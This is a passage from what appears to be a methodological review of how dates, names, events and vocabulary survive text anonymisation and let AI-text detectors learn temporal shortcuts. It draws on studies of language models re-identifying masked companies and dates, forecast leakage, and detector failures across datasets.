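More recent tests use language models as intruders. Krčo and colleagues generated texts about imaginary people with realistic combinations of age, job, home and other characteristics, based on US census data. They ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts and asked a model to infer the characteristics. A person counted as identified if the model found a direct identifier, such as a name, or if fewer than five people in the US were likely to share the characteristics it found. The risk of identification was 44 percent when the texts gave the details in a standard form and 69 percent when they expressed them in unusual ways.

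The result depends on what the intruder can use. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which applies this test to Malaysia, tells the model to reason about time as if the date were 1 January 2000. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies intruders that can search the web, and notes that a text that is anonymous today may become identifiable as more information appears elsewhere.

In the check used by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9 percent of the companies after replacement with placeholders, but only 9.0 percent after the rewriting method. A seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile reports better results for a similar method, "entity neutering", with language models identifying the companies in more than 500,000 financial news articles no more often than by chance. Earnings calls are long, averaging about 9,500 tokens, so they probably contain more clues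 for an intruder than news articles do.

### A training corpus without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used placeholders on a much larger scale. They wanted models to answer questions from supplied documents instead of memorised facts, so they replaced the names in the training data and trained models from scratch. Their smallest corpus contained about 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news articles, and their largest contained 20 billion.

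Cohen and colleagues estimated from a manual check of 50 documents that the anonymising software had missed 10 to 13 percent of entity mentions. The software also did not link different names for the same person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally received different tokens. The researchers deliberately kept dates and numbers because they thought a model might need them to understand a text.

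This was enough for their aim. One model trained on the anonymised texts answered 2.9 percent of factual questions correctly without any documents to consult, compared with 34.1 percent for the same kind of model trained on the original texts. When they replaced only half of the names that the software had found, the model answered 20.9 percent correctly, so partial anonymisation left much of the knowledge in place.

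The same procedure would do much less to hide dates from a detector. The bridge report would still begin with "Thursday 12 March 2026". The names the procedure missed could also matter more. Cohen and colleagues expected most of them to be rare names, which contribute little to a model's general knowledge. But the name of someone who first appeared in the news last month is also rare, and it may be among the best evidence of when an article was written.

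### Hiding a person and hiding a date

Most anonymisation tools exist to protect privacy. Their designers ask whether a reader could identify a person, while researchers who want to remove temporal cues need to ask whether a reader could date the text. The two questions often have different answers:

| Detail in the bridge report | Could it identify a private person? | Could it date the report? |
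|---|---|---|
| "Tom Ellery" | Yes | Probably not |
| "a bakery beside the bridge" | Yes, with local knowledge | Probably not |
| "Mayor Elena Varga" | No, she is a public figure | Yes |
| "2026" | Not by itself | Yes |
| "AI assistant" | No | Roughly |

Privacy rules can require less removal than a collection of texts for machine-text detection needs. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains two permitted methods for medical records. Under one, a hospital must remove every part of a patient's dates except the year, and must also hide years that reveal an age over 89. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes software designed to replace all years anyway, because a note such as "CABG 1996", which records heart surgery in that year, could narrow down who the patient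 was.

Some date shifts are also too small to hide the period. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* moved each patient's dates back by 1 to 31 days, which conceals the day of an appointment but rarely the year. A later version of the intensive-care database, described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), used larger shifts, but each patient's record includes an approximate true period, such as 2011–2013, so that researchers can take account of changes in medical practice.

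Anonymisation tools for news and social media often leave the names of public figures in the text. The software for *POLygraph* (2024), a Polish fake-news collection, hides every name it finds unless the name appears in an index of public figures. Riabi and colleagues also kept the names of politicians, journalists and well-known events, partly because a classifier can use what it has learned about them. Keeping these names is reasonable for privacy, but the names of presidents, ministers and major events date a news article most precisely.

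The tests also differ in how accurate a guess must be. Wu and colleagues counted a date as recovered only if the guess was within seven days of the true one, which happened for 6.0 percent of the transcripts with placeholders and 2.8 percent of the rewritten ones. A detector needs much less accuracy. If the human texts in a collection are from 2026 and the generator's training cutoff is in 2024, a guess that is off by six months can still put a text on the correct side of the cutoff.

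## Why cues survive anonymisation

Even if software replaces every name, date and price in the bridge report, a reader can still work out roughly when someone wrote it. This sentence, for example, keeps its most useful clue:

> [PERSON_1], who took office in [DATE_3], said that the city's AI assistant would handle refunds for the new [MONEY_2] toll.

Few cities had an AI assistant that could process refunds before the mid-2020s. Other clues remain elsewhere in the report:

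| What remains | Kind of clue | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Corwen", if the software misses it | Missed name | One particular storm |
| A bridge that reopened after something destroyed it | Event described but not named | The exact month, for a reader who knows the bridge |
| A rebuilt bridge, a new toll and a coming election | Combination of harmless details | A short period in one city's history |
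| "AI assistant" | Vocabulary of a period | Probably the mid-2020s or later |

Missing "Corwen" would be the only error by the named-entity recognition software, because the other clues are not names or dates and it is not meant to find them.

### Names that remain

Anonymisation software misses some names, as the previous section described, and can leave others in place by design. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) wanted GPT-3.5 to judge whether a headline was good news for a company without using what it had learned about that company. Their program replaced the company's name, and up to 20 of its products and services, with "Blahblahblah". One headline became "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah; Blahblahblah stock slips". The program hid Microsoft and Xbox but not the video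 game, whose delay dates the headline to August 2020. In a headline about merger talks between two chipmakers, the program hid AMD but kept Xilinx, because it replaced only one company's name at a time.

Anonymisation software tends to miss rare names, so the names it leaves in may also be more common in one class than the other. If journalists mention obscure people and places while a generator mostly invents ordinary ones, the remaining names will appear mainly in the human texts.

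### Events described without a name

Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about where the 44th president of the world's most powerful country was born. It contains no name, but it can only refer to Barack Obama. They think only a small minority of factual statements identify their subject this way. Such statements are probably more common in news, since much of a news article describes an event.

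Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, showed GPT-4o a statement from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. They had masked the names, numbers, places and dates, leaving phrases such as "Our adjusted EPS of number_e increased". GPT-4o still identified the company and the period, the first quarter of 2018. The masked text described a large order that the customer had asked to delay, political events that had affected production, and a rise in earnings "helped by change in the tax laws". The tax reference fits the period well, because the United States cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018. We can't tell from GPT-4o's answer which clues it used.

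### Harmless details in combination

A detail that fits many dates can still help to identify one. Suppose an article mentions an election campaign, a drought and record petrol prices, and each of these occurs in one month out of ten. If they are independent, all three coincide in one month out of 1,000. Over 20 years, or 240 months, we would expect about 0.24 other months to fit, so the true month is probably the only one that does. Real details are often related, as record petrol prices and high inflation are, and related details narrow down the date less.

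*Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, by Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), shows how much such details can reveal about a company. The researchers removed company names, people, dates and price movements from news about large US companies, and checked the result with a separate program. Each masked text kept up to six news items and a description of the company's circumstances, such as its sector and recent performance. The researchers then asked several models to identify the company behind each of 400 masked texts from four options. The three wrong options were companies in the same sector, with a similar size and amount of news.

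The commercial models identified the right company in 62 to 74 percent of cases, while guessing from the amount of news alone would have given 28 percent. Dehkordi and colleagues point out that a drug approval or a number of stores can be enough to identify a company. Laya, an open model, was right in only 32 percent of cases, so the clues were of little use to a weaker model. The models also chose from four candidates, which is much easier than naming a company without a list.

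Some researchers keep such details because their task requires them. *CAME* (2026), a paper on forecasting company revenue, replaces each company's name with "Entity X" but keeps the financial quarter, the currency, the size of its revenue and its past results. *CAME* warns that these details may still identify the company.

### Vocabulary and verb tense

Another of Glasserman and Lin's headlines lost the name "Walgreens" but kept the words "Amid Pandemic", which place it in 2020 or soon after. Most changes in vocabulary are less obvious, but many small differences can add up. Research on document dating has used this since at least 2005, when, according to *It's High Time*, researchers built a separate model of word frequencies for each period and looked for the period whose vocabulary best matched a text. In its simplest form, the score for a period is

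score(period) = Σ ln p(word | period)

where the sum runs over the words in the text. If all periods are equally likely beforehand, the one with the highest score is the best estimate.

Suppose 20 words in an article are each 10 percent more common in texts from 2026 than in texts from 2024. If the words are independent, they multiply the odds that the article is from 2026 by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. That raises the probability from 50 to 87 percent, even if none of them is a name or a date. In a real text, related words tend to occur together, so the effect would be smaller.

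Masking years removes some of the best evidence. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) describes a 2015 competition in which teams estimated the dates of newspaper texts. One team looked for stated years, linked names to Wikipedia, compared phrases with Google's records of their use over time, and looked for known changes in the language. Looking for stated years was the most precise of the four methods. Another system assigned texts to 50-year periods with 73.3 percent accuracy.

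More recent systems learn such cues from the text itself. *Chronologic* (2026) trained a classifier on 4,325 human-written texts from 1700 to 2020. The classifier assigns a decade to a passage of at most 256 tokens, shorter than many news articles. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found that embeddings of speeches correlated significantly with the speeches' dates. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that models use to represent a text's meaning. A detector that uses them may therefore receive information about date even if its developers don't want it to, though the correlation doesn't show how much of that information would remain if names and years were removed.

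Decades and half-centuries are too coarse to separate 2024 from 2026. The best evidence on shorter gaps comes from a membership-inference benchmark, where a word-count classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.60 on paper abstracts. That is a weak signal for any single text, but a detector could combine it with other signals.

Verb tense is another possible cue. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), researchers gave open models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and measured which tense the models predicted next. They used this to estimate the year each model treated as the present. The estimate matched the training cutoff year for three of seven models and was one or two years too early for the other four.

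A generator with a 2024 training cutoff may write that a country "will hold" an election in 2025, while a journalist writing in 2026 would say that it "held" one. Replacing "2025" with [DATE] does not change the verb. One verb is weak evidence, since journalists also write about the future, but a classifier could easily learn a consistent difference in tense across a collection.

### What the reader already knows

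Removing dates does little if the reader recognises the events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o sets of undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine for each day, with the names left in, and asked when they had appeared.

| Headlines | Correct year | Correct month and year | Correct day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o's training cutoff | 98.5% | 90.4% | 47.0% |
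| After the cutoff | 28.8% | 20.7% | 7.9% |

GPT-4o could easily date text from periods its training data covered, but had difficulty with the same kind of text from other periods. A newer model may easily date headlines that GPT-4o can't.

A fine-tuned classifier can use an event as a cue without knowing when it happened. Suppose 200 human articles in its training data mention a bridge that reopened with a toll, and no machine article does. The classifier can learn to associate this detail with the human label, even if no language model could date the reopening. A collection can therefore pass a test in which language models try to guess when events happened and still contain cues that a trained detector can use.

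### How often models recover the company or the date

The most thorough measurements come from finance, where researchers anonymise texts so that language models can't use knowledge of what happened later. Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) developed entity neutering, the masking and paraphrasing method mentioned earlier.

The strongest evidence that anonymisation works comes from a study of news articles in which language models could only guess the companies. The method also kept much of the meaning. According to the abstract published by the Universidad de Chile, when the companies remained hidden, a model rated the anonymised article the same as the original, as good or bad news, more than 90 percent of the time.

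Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same approach on chief executives' opening statements in earnings calls from 2006 to 2023, and on headlines from 2000 onwards. GPT-4o had much more success with the statements than with the headlines. The table compares these results with those of Wu and colleagues, whose masking and rewriting procedure also follows Engelberg and colleagues.

| Study | Masked text | Company identified | Date identified |
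|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Earnings calls with placeholders | 66.9% | 6.0%, within a week |
| Wu and colleagues | Earnings calls, masked and rewritten | 9.0% | 2.8%, within a week |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Opening statements, large companies | 65.8% | 44.7%, correct year |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Opening statements, small companies | 30.9% | 33.3%, correct year |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | A month of headlines about one company | 21.1% | 19.7%, correct year |
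| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Single headlines, largest companies | 7.5% | – |

Guessing one of the 18 years at random would be right for about 6 percent of the opening statements, so 33 to 45 percent is well above chance. For Apple, GPT-4o identified the company every time and the exact quarter 93 percent of the time. By contrast, the result for single headlines is hardly better than always naming the company with the most headlines, which would be right 7.0 percent of the time.

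Length probably explains much of the difference, since a masked headline may say only that a company reported its earnings.

Identification also depends on what the model reading the text already knows. All the opening statements came from before GPT-4o's cutoff, while Wu and colleagues mainly studied calls from after the cutoff of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. The rewriting procedure also stops when a model fails to identify the text, so a low identification rate is partly a result of the procedure. Another model might notice something the first one missed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that such a test can prove that clues remain but not that they are gone.

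High accuracy can also mislead. GPT-4o gave the correct year for 50.5 percent of the monthly headline groups from January 2022 to September 2023, compared with 19.7 percent for the whole period before the cutoff. Its guesses over that whole period were on average about three years too late. The model may guess a recent year when it is unsure, which would often be right for recent headlines.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried replacing each headline with a single sentence about its likely effect on the company. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico", for example, became a sentence saying that the firm could gain revenue from new consumers in an unnamed place. For seven large technology companies, GPT-4o then identified the correct year only 3.5 to 12.2 percent of the time, not far above chance. This method hides dates well, but it would be useless for testing a detector because almost none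 of the original wording remains.

### What the masking costs

Hiding names can improve a model's judgement. Glasserman and Lin simulated buying shares after headlines that GPT-3.5 considered good news and selling them after bad news, ignoring trading costs. For the years covered by the model's training data, they compared the average daily returns:

| Headlines | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
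|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 |
| Thomson Reuters | 0.11% | 0.14% | 0.02 |

GPT-3.5 should have done better with the original headlines if it had mainly used its memory of what happened next. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company distracted the model more than hindsight helped it. For example, GPT-3.5 considered it good news that Facebook would not extend European privacy law to the rest of the world, but considered it bad news when the company's name was hidden. The shares then fell 0.6 percent. For headlines from after the training cutoff, hiding names helped in one collection and hurt in the other, and neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

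Wu and colleagues found the opposite on earnings calls, where masking made predictions of credit downgrades less informative. They also found no sign that the model had benefited from hindsight on the original transcripts, since its estimates were no more accurate for calls from before its cutoff than for later ones. The masking therefore removed useful information but no measurable hindsight. Keeping either the numbers and dates or the names of people and organisations restored more of the original estimate than keeping places or other names. The loss also appeared with larger models and with short headlines.

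A model does not necessarily use every clue available to it. Dehkordi and colleagues found that restoring the hidden details did not improve the predictions of d1-ultra, the model best at recognising masked companies. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 often mentioned dates but rarely changed its verdict when the years changed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes testing for hindsight instead of trying to remove it.

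These drawbacks of masking don't apply directly to detectors. A financial forecast depends on what a company did, which masking hides. A detector is supposed to use how a text is written, and placeholders leave most of the wording in place. Researchers who test detectors can therefore hide more facts than finance researchers can without losing the information they need.

### Dating each claim

One can ask when each statement in a text first became knowable, instead of looking for names. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) do this in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* to check whether a model meant to forecast from a past date has used later information. They split the model's explanation into single claims and define τ(c) as the earliest time the public could have known claim c. If τ(c) is later than the date the model is meant to forecast from, the claim is a leak.

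To avoid looking up every claim, they sort claims into nine types and treat them in three ways:

| Types of claim | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions; stable facts | The US Supreme Court has nine justices | Accept |
| Conditions at a given time; measurements; comparisons; events; publications | Microsoft won a $10 billion contract on 25 October 2019 | Find the earliest date |
| The outcome to be predicted; its consequences | A basketball player's new contract, when the task is to predict his salary | Count as a leak |

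In one example, a model had to predict, as if on 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of the seven claims in its explanation described events in August. Another three concerned a settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model also dated to August, but a search showed that it happened on 29 September. The last claim mentioned Musk's $20 million fine, which revealed the answer.

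Zhang and colleagues also use Shapley values to measure how much each claim influences the model's prediction. They give the model different subsets of the claims and average the change in its prediction when a claim is added. Leaked claims accounted for 46 percent of the total influence in this example.

In this example, the software misclassified the three August events as timeless definitions, so it never checked their dates. This did no harm because the events preceded 1 September, but the same mistake could let a later event through.

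Vague claims are harder to catch. In another example, a model had to rank five healthcare shares as if on 1 December 2019, before the public knew about COVID-19. A language model without a search tool checked for later information and removed the three most explicit claims about the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine. It missed a share price from January 2020 and a reference to a "vaccine development catalyst", which came from March 2020. The first model's new ranking still scored 0.95 out of 1. That model may have used the vague claims or remembered the outcome without writing it down.

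Such checks worked better on average. For 1,942 forecasting questions about events before the models' cutoffs, one round of checking and correction reduced Qwen3.5-35B's leaked share of influence from 5.2 to 1.6 percent.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for explanations of forecasts, but the same idea could help to find residual cues in a collection of texts. A text that reports only true claims can't be older than its most recent one:

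earliest possible date = max τ(c)

According to the original bridge report, a storm destroyed the bridge and the mayor reopened it on 12 March 2026. People could have known about the destruction in January 2025, but the report can't predate the reopening. A claim-by-claim check could also flag the mention of the AI assistant, which named-entity recognition would ignore. But once placeholders hide the city, a search may not find the right bridge, and the check can't detect cues in vocabulary or verb tense that aren't part of any claim.

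### Placeholders as a cue

Anonymisation can also make the two classes easier to tell apart. Suppose human texts contain an average of six placeholders and machine texts an average of two, because the generator had fewer facts to work with. Suppose also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. A rule that labels a text as human if it has four or more placeholders would be right this often:

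- Human texts: 1 − e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2 + 6³/6) = 84.9 percent
- Machine texts: e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) = 85.7 percent

With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the rule is about 85 percent accurate, although it uses only a count. Its false-positive rate is about 15 percent, and the false positives are human texts that mention few names and dates. Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, because texts differ in length and subject, so the rule would probably be somewhat less accurate in practice.

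The human texts contained more names and dates than the machine texts before anonymisation, and placeholders make this difference easier to learn. "Elena Varga" may appear in only one article, so learning a weight for that name doesn't help a word-count classifier with articles that mention other people. Once [PERSON] replaces every name, the classifier needs to learn the weight of only one word. Numbered placeholders can be even more revealing, because [PERSON_6] appears only in texts that mention at least six people.

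Anonymisation tools leave different numbers of placeholders. In the transcripts studied by Wu and colleagues, a named-entity recogniser marked 18.9 percent of the tokens for replacement, while placeholders made up 11.5 percent of the text produced by the rewriting method. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but researchers who used one tool for human texts and another for machine texts could easily add a new difference between the classes. Swapping names between texts, as *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* proposes, avoids conspicuous tags but does not change how many names each text contains.

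### Anonymising only the human texts

Researchers may have good reason to anonymise only the human texts, which contain details about real people. Any placeholder then reveals that a text is human. If the number of placeholders per human text followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of six, only about 0.25 percent of these texts (e⁻⁶) would have none. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a rule that labels texts with a placeholder as human and the rest as machine-written would be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

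If only the human texts are anonymised, a detector can learn to treat placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]" as a sign of human writing. This rule would fail badly in use, because students and journalists don't write placeholders, and the detector could label their ordinary essays as machine-written. The dates left in the machine texts would also become a sign of machine writing, so anonymising one class wouldn't remove the original cue.

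This can happen on a smaller scale even when researchers treat both classes the same way, as with Ozaman's placeholders for contact details and identity numbers in AINA-KK.

### Rewriting the human texts with a model

Having a language model rewrite the texts avoids placeholders but puts the model's wording into human texts. Wu and colleagues' procedure, for example, changed the opening "Speaking first today" to "We will begin today with remarks from".

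Rewriting can also affect one class more than the other, even if researchers run the same program on both. In this procedure, GPT-4o-mini paraphrases a text only if a model can still identify it after masking. Suppose a model can still identify 60 percent of the human articles and 10 percent of the machine articles, because the human ones contain more specific detail. A detector trained on the result could learn to treat phrases GPT-4o-mini often uses as a sign of a human author, and later label that model's own writing as human.

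A rewriting model may also replace a text's period vocabulary with modern words. *Chronologic* included texts from outside its main period, 1831 to 1930, partly because models that imitate old prose can slip into 21st-century language or sound too archaic. If a model rewrote only the human texts in a collection, modern spellings such as "today" for "to-day" could become a sign of a human author, the reverse of what Suvanto and colleagues found in the detective novels.

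## What the shortcut does to benchmark results, and how to test for it

A detector that relies on temporal markers can do well on one collection and badly on another, even if it recognises machine writing equally well in both. Suppose 40 percent of the texts in a benchmark contain a marker that gives away the label, and the detector gets all of these right. For the other 60 percent it has to go by the writing, and it gets 70 percent of them right. Its accuracy is

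0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

In another collection, markers may be just as common but unrelated to authorship. If the detector still follows them, it will be right about half the time on those texts:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%

If the markers point to the wrong label, the detector misclassifies every text that contains one, and its accuracy falls to 42 percent. A detector that judged every text by its writing alone, with the same success rate, would score 70 percent in all three cases.

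### Who benefits and who loses

The effect on human writers can differ greatly from the effect on machine texts. Suppose the marker is a mention of a 2026 event, which the detector treats as proof of a human author, and half the texts in each collection are human.

| Collection | Human texts with the marker | Machine texts with the marker | Human texts labelled correctly | Machine texts labelled correctly | Accuracy |
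|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only in human texts | 80% | 0% | 94% | 70% | 82% |
| Marker equally common in both | 40% | 40% | 82% | 42% | 62% |
| Marker only in machine texts | 0% | 80% | 70% | 14% | 42% |

In the first collection, the false-positive rate is 6 percent because most of the human texts contain the marker, which keeps the detector from flagging them. Essays about the Middle Ages lack the marker, so the detector would wrongly flag 30 percent of them, five times the rate in the benchmark results. The real gap could be larger, because a detector may also learn to treat the absence of recent events as a sign of machine text.

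The detector catches 70 percent of the machine texts in the first collection, but it would miss any machine text that mentions an event from 2026. A user could therefore evade it by pasting a recent news report into the prompt.

The shortcut can also cause a benchmark to rank detectors in the wrong order. A detector that ignores dates and is right 75 percent of the time on every collection would score seven points below this detector on the first collection and 13 points above it on the second. Researchers who relied on the first result would choose the detector that is worse for most other purposes.

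A detector that works well for its first users may not do so for long. When developers release generators with 2026 training cutoffs, machine texts will start to mention events from 2026 even when the prompt doesn't. The detector's accuracy would then fall from 82 percent towards 62, even if the new generators wrote in the same style as the old ones. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on academic publishing, warns more generally that fixed test collections become outdated quickly as models, prompts and people's editing habits change.

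These figures are only an illustration, but researchers have measured similar failures with other shortcuts.

### Detectors on unfamiliar collections

Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a benchmark for machine-text detectors, in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*. They found simple giveaways in 98.5 percent of its texts by Claude, such as an opening line announcing the abstract that follows. Detectors trained on DetectRL used these patterns as shortcuts, which made them easier to fool. A detector with a temporal shortcut would have a similar weakness, since adding a reference to one recent event to a machine text might change how the detector classifies it.

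Pudasaini and colleagues tested how well detectors work on a collection they weren't trained on. They trained four kinds of classifier on PAN's 2025 data, which consists of fiction, essays and news, and on a collection from the COLING 2025 conference, which includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine texts that the detector flags.

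| Classifier | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

Labelling every COLING text as machine-written would score about 77, because more than 60 percent of them are. By this measure, no classifier trained on PAN did better on COLING than that rule. The classifiers' ranking also changed between test sets. Among those trained on COLING, logistic regression did worst on COLING itself and best on PAN.

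A classifier can also have a high F1 score while wrongly flagging most human texts. Pudasaini and colleagues report that the random forest trained on COLING wrongly flagged 2,753 human texts in a 10,000-text test and correctly cleared 967. Its false-positive rate was therefore 74 percent, although its F1 score was about 80.

The classifiers also missed some texts by new generators. The best PAN classifier missed 23.3 percent of texts by GPT-5.2 but only 0.4 percent of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 3.4 percent of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18.4 percent of the Gemini ones.

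These results don't isolate the effect of time, because PAN and COLING differ in genre, length, generators and human writers, any of which could explain them. The classifiers also worked from measures of style and layout, none of which records the years or events in a text. The closest measure, the proportion of nouns and numerals, could reflect dates only indirectly. The most influential feature on COLING was the number of paragraphs. The machine texts that the random forest correctly identified had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it correctly identified had a median of 17. The study is therefore good evidence that a high score can depend on quirks of a dataset, but it doesn't measure how often those quirks include dates.

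More encouragingly, when Pudasaini and colleagues combined the four PAN classifiers, the average F1 score on a third collection was 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the best single classifier. The same features must have contained much information that carries over to other texts.

Fine-tuned detectors, which read the words in a text, have more opportunity to learn about dates. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) removed article dates and other obvious giveaways, then trained such detectors on texts from seven generators, six kinds of prompt and four kinds of writing. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate on texts like those in training, but their accuracy fell substantially on others.

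For each of 80 linguistic features, the researchers then measured how much the difference between human and machine texts changed from training to test, and compared that change with accuracy. Verb tense and pronoun use were among the features associated with accuracy, but no feature explained every case.

Tense can reveal when an author was writing, but it also varies with genre. A product review describes past experiences, while a scientific abstract often uses the present. With 80 features, about four would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance in any one comparison. The result makes tense worth checking as a residual cue, but it doesn't show that detectors use tense to date texts.

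### When a feature changes sign

In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the kind of complete reversal assumed in the last row of the first table, but with a different feature. They took excerpts from seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, and trained three open language models further on each author's work. They then gave each model the first 30 tokens of an excerpt to continue.

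Fast-DetectGPT had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT texts. On the literary imitations, it scored 0.33 for those written by Llama-3.1-8B, 0.18 for Phi-4 and 0.09 for Qwen3-4B. A score of 0.09 means that the detector rated the human text as more machine-like than the imitation in 91 percent of random pairs. The score of a detector based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 0.26 on ChatGPT texts to 0.76 on the Qwen imitations.

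Gao and colleagues call this the "feature-inversion trap". To find the feature responsible, they searched the internal activations of GPT-2, an early language model, for a direction in which human and machine texts differed one way in ordinary writing and the opposite way in the imitations. The more strongly a collection showed this reversal, the worse most detectors did on it. The researchers link the feature to how varied the text is. Human writing is usually more varied than machine writing, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals.

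Both versions come from the same opening and imitate the same author, so the experiment doesn't compare old texts with new ones and, like the cross-collection tests, doesn't isolate the effect of time. The age of the books could still have contributed to the reversals, because works by Austen and Dickens are common in training data, and likelihood-based detectors can misclassify very familiar human texts as machine-written. Reversals were rarer with blog posts, which a model is less likely to have memorised, but the blog experiment also used different generators and prompts.

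The study shows that a feature that is an excellent guide in one setting can be systematically misleading in another. Dates could behave the same way when the human texts predate the generator in one setting and postdate it in another.

### Reading a rise in detector scores as a rise in machine writing

Researchers also use detectors to estimate how much text machines now write. They typically compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release and attribute an increase in the detector's scores to machine writing. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which applies this approach to government documents, cites an estimate that, soon after the release, language models had modified 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences.

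As subjects change over time, a detector that reacts to new events, names or vocabulary may produce different scores even if the share of machine writing stays the same. Researchers can measure false positives on texts from 2021, but not on a random sample from 2025, because its authorship is uncertain.

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied social-media posts that fact-checkers had examined. Two fine-tuned detectors together flagged 0.93 percent of the posts from 2021 and 1.85 percent of those from 2023. The sample had about 25,000 posts per year, so the increase is roughly 230 posts.

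The researchers conclude that models had generated or modified at least 1.7 percent of the 2023 posts, because at least 93 percent of the flags were correct when they tested the detectors on labelled benchmarks. But about half or more of the texts in those benchmarks were machine-written. When machine texts are rare, false positives make up a larger share of the flags. If s is the share of machine texts,

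flagged share = s × detection rate + (1 − s) × false-positive rate

On a benchmark of social-media posts, the two detectors together caught 49.9 percent of machine texts. If all the flags from 2021 were mistakes and the false-positive rate stayed at 0.93 percent, then

s = (1.85 − 0.93) / (49.9 − 0.93) = 1.9 percent

This happens to be close to the published estimate, because the detectors also missed about half of the machine texts, but only about half of the flags would be correct. The result is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If new subjects had raised that rate to 1.4 percent by 2023, the estimate would fall to 0.9 percent, and at 1.85 percent it would be zero.

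Macko and colleagues suggest using flags from 2019 and earlier as a baseline for errors, but they don't adjust for changes of subject. They report that the flagged share of posts about the 2024 US election rose from 0.44 percent at the start of the data to 2.39 percent in November. People may have used language models more as the election approached, but the posts probably also changed in subject and tone. Some of the increase after ChatGPT's release is probably real, since machine writing became more common, but its exact size is much less certain.

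Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, dealt with this problem by using a comparison group. They scored 274,411 posts with Fast-DetectGPT and compared the change in scores from 2021–22 to 2024–25 in advice communities with the change in hobby communities. Any drift that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

The average score, which is higher for machine-like text, fell by 0.102 in the advice communities and by 0.155 in the hobby communities. Other changes in the posts are a more likely explanation than Reddit becoming more human since ChatGPT's release. The scoring model, GPT-Neo, dates from 2021, so unfamiliar products and events could have made the later posts look more human, although Ibrahim and Zaki did not test this.

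The difference between the groups was 0.053. To convert it into a share of posts, the researchers had four models write Reddit posts and measured how much higher these scored than human ones. The gap ranged from 1.56 to 2.48, so the share of machine-written posts rose by an estimated 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities.

The comparison group controls for changes that affect all of Reddit, but not for changes in what one group writes about. If new products and vocabulary lowered the scores of hobby posts by 0.155 and advice posts by only 0.102, the same difference would appear without any extra machine writing. Ibrahim and Zaki did adjust for post length, but this barely changed the result.

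They also had a good test for false trends, but applied it only to the number of posts. They repeated that analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT could not have caused any effect that appeared. Running the detector at such dates would show how far the groups' scores drift apart when almost nobody is using a chatbot.

*SnapJudge* (2026) partly tests for this shortcut in scientific papers. Most of the detector's training data came from papers written in 2020, so the researchers checked for false positives on papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021 before estimating machine writing from 2023 to 2026. A rise in false positives between 2018 and 2021 would cast doubt on the later estimates, while a stable rate would make them more credible, though the rate could still have changed by 2026. The study also reports results for mathematical proofs separately from other prose. Proofs rarely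 mention current events, so an increase in detected machine writing there is less likely to be due to changing subjects.

### When a date is legitimate evidence

A verified publication date is real evidence about whether a machine wrote a text, so one could argue that a detector should use it. If a library has a printed copy of an essay from 1995, a modern language model did not write it, however machine-like its style. But an investigator can reach that conclusion without a detector.

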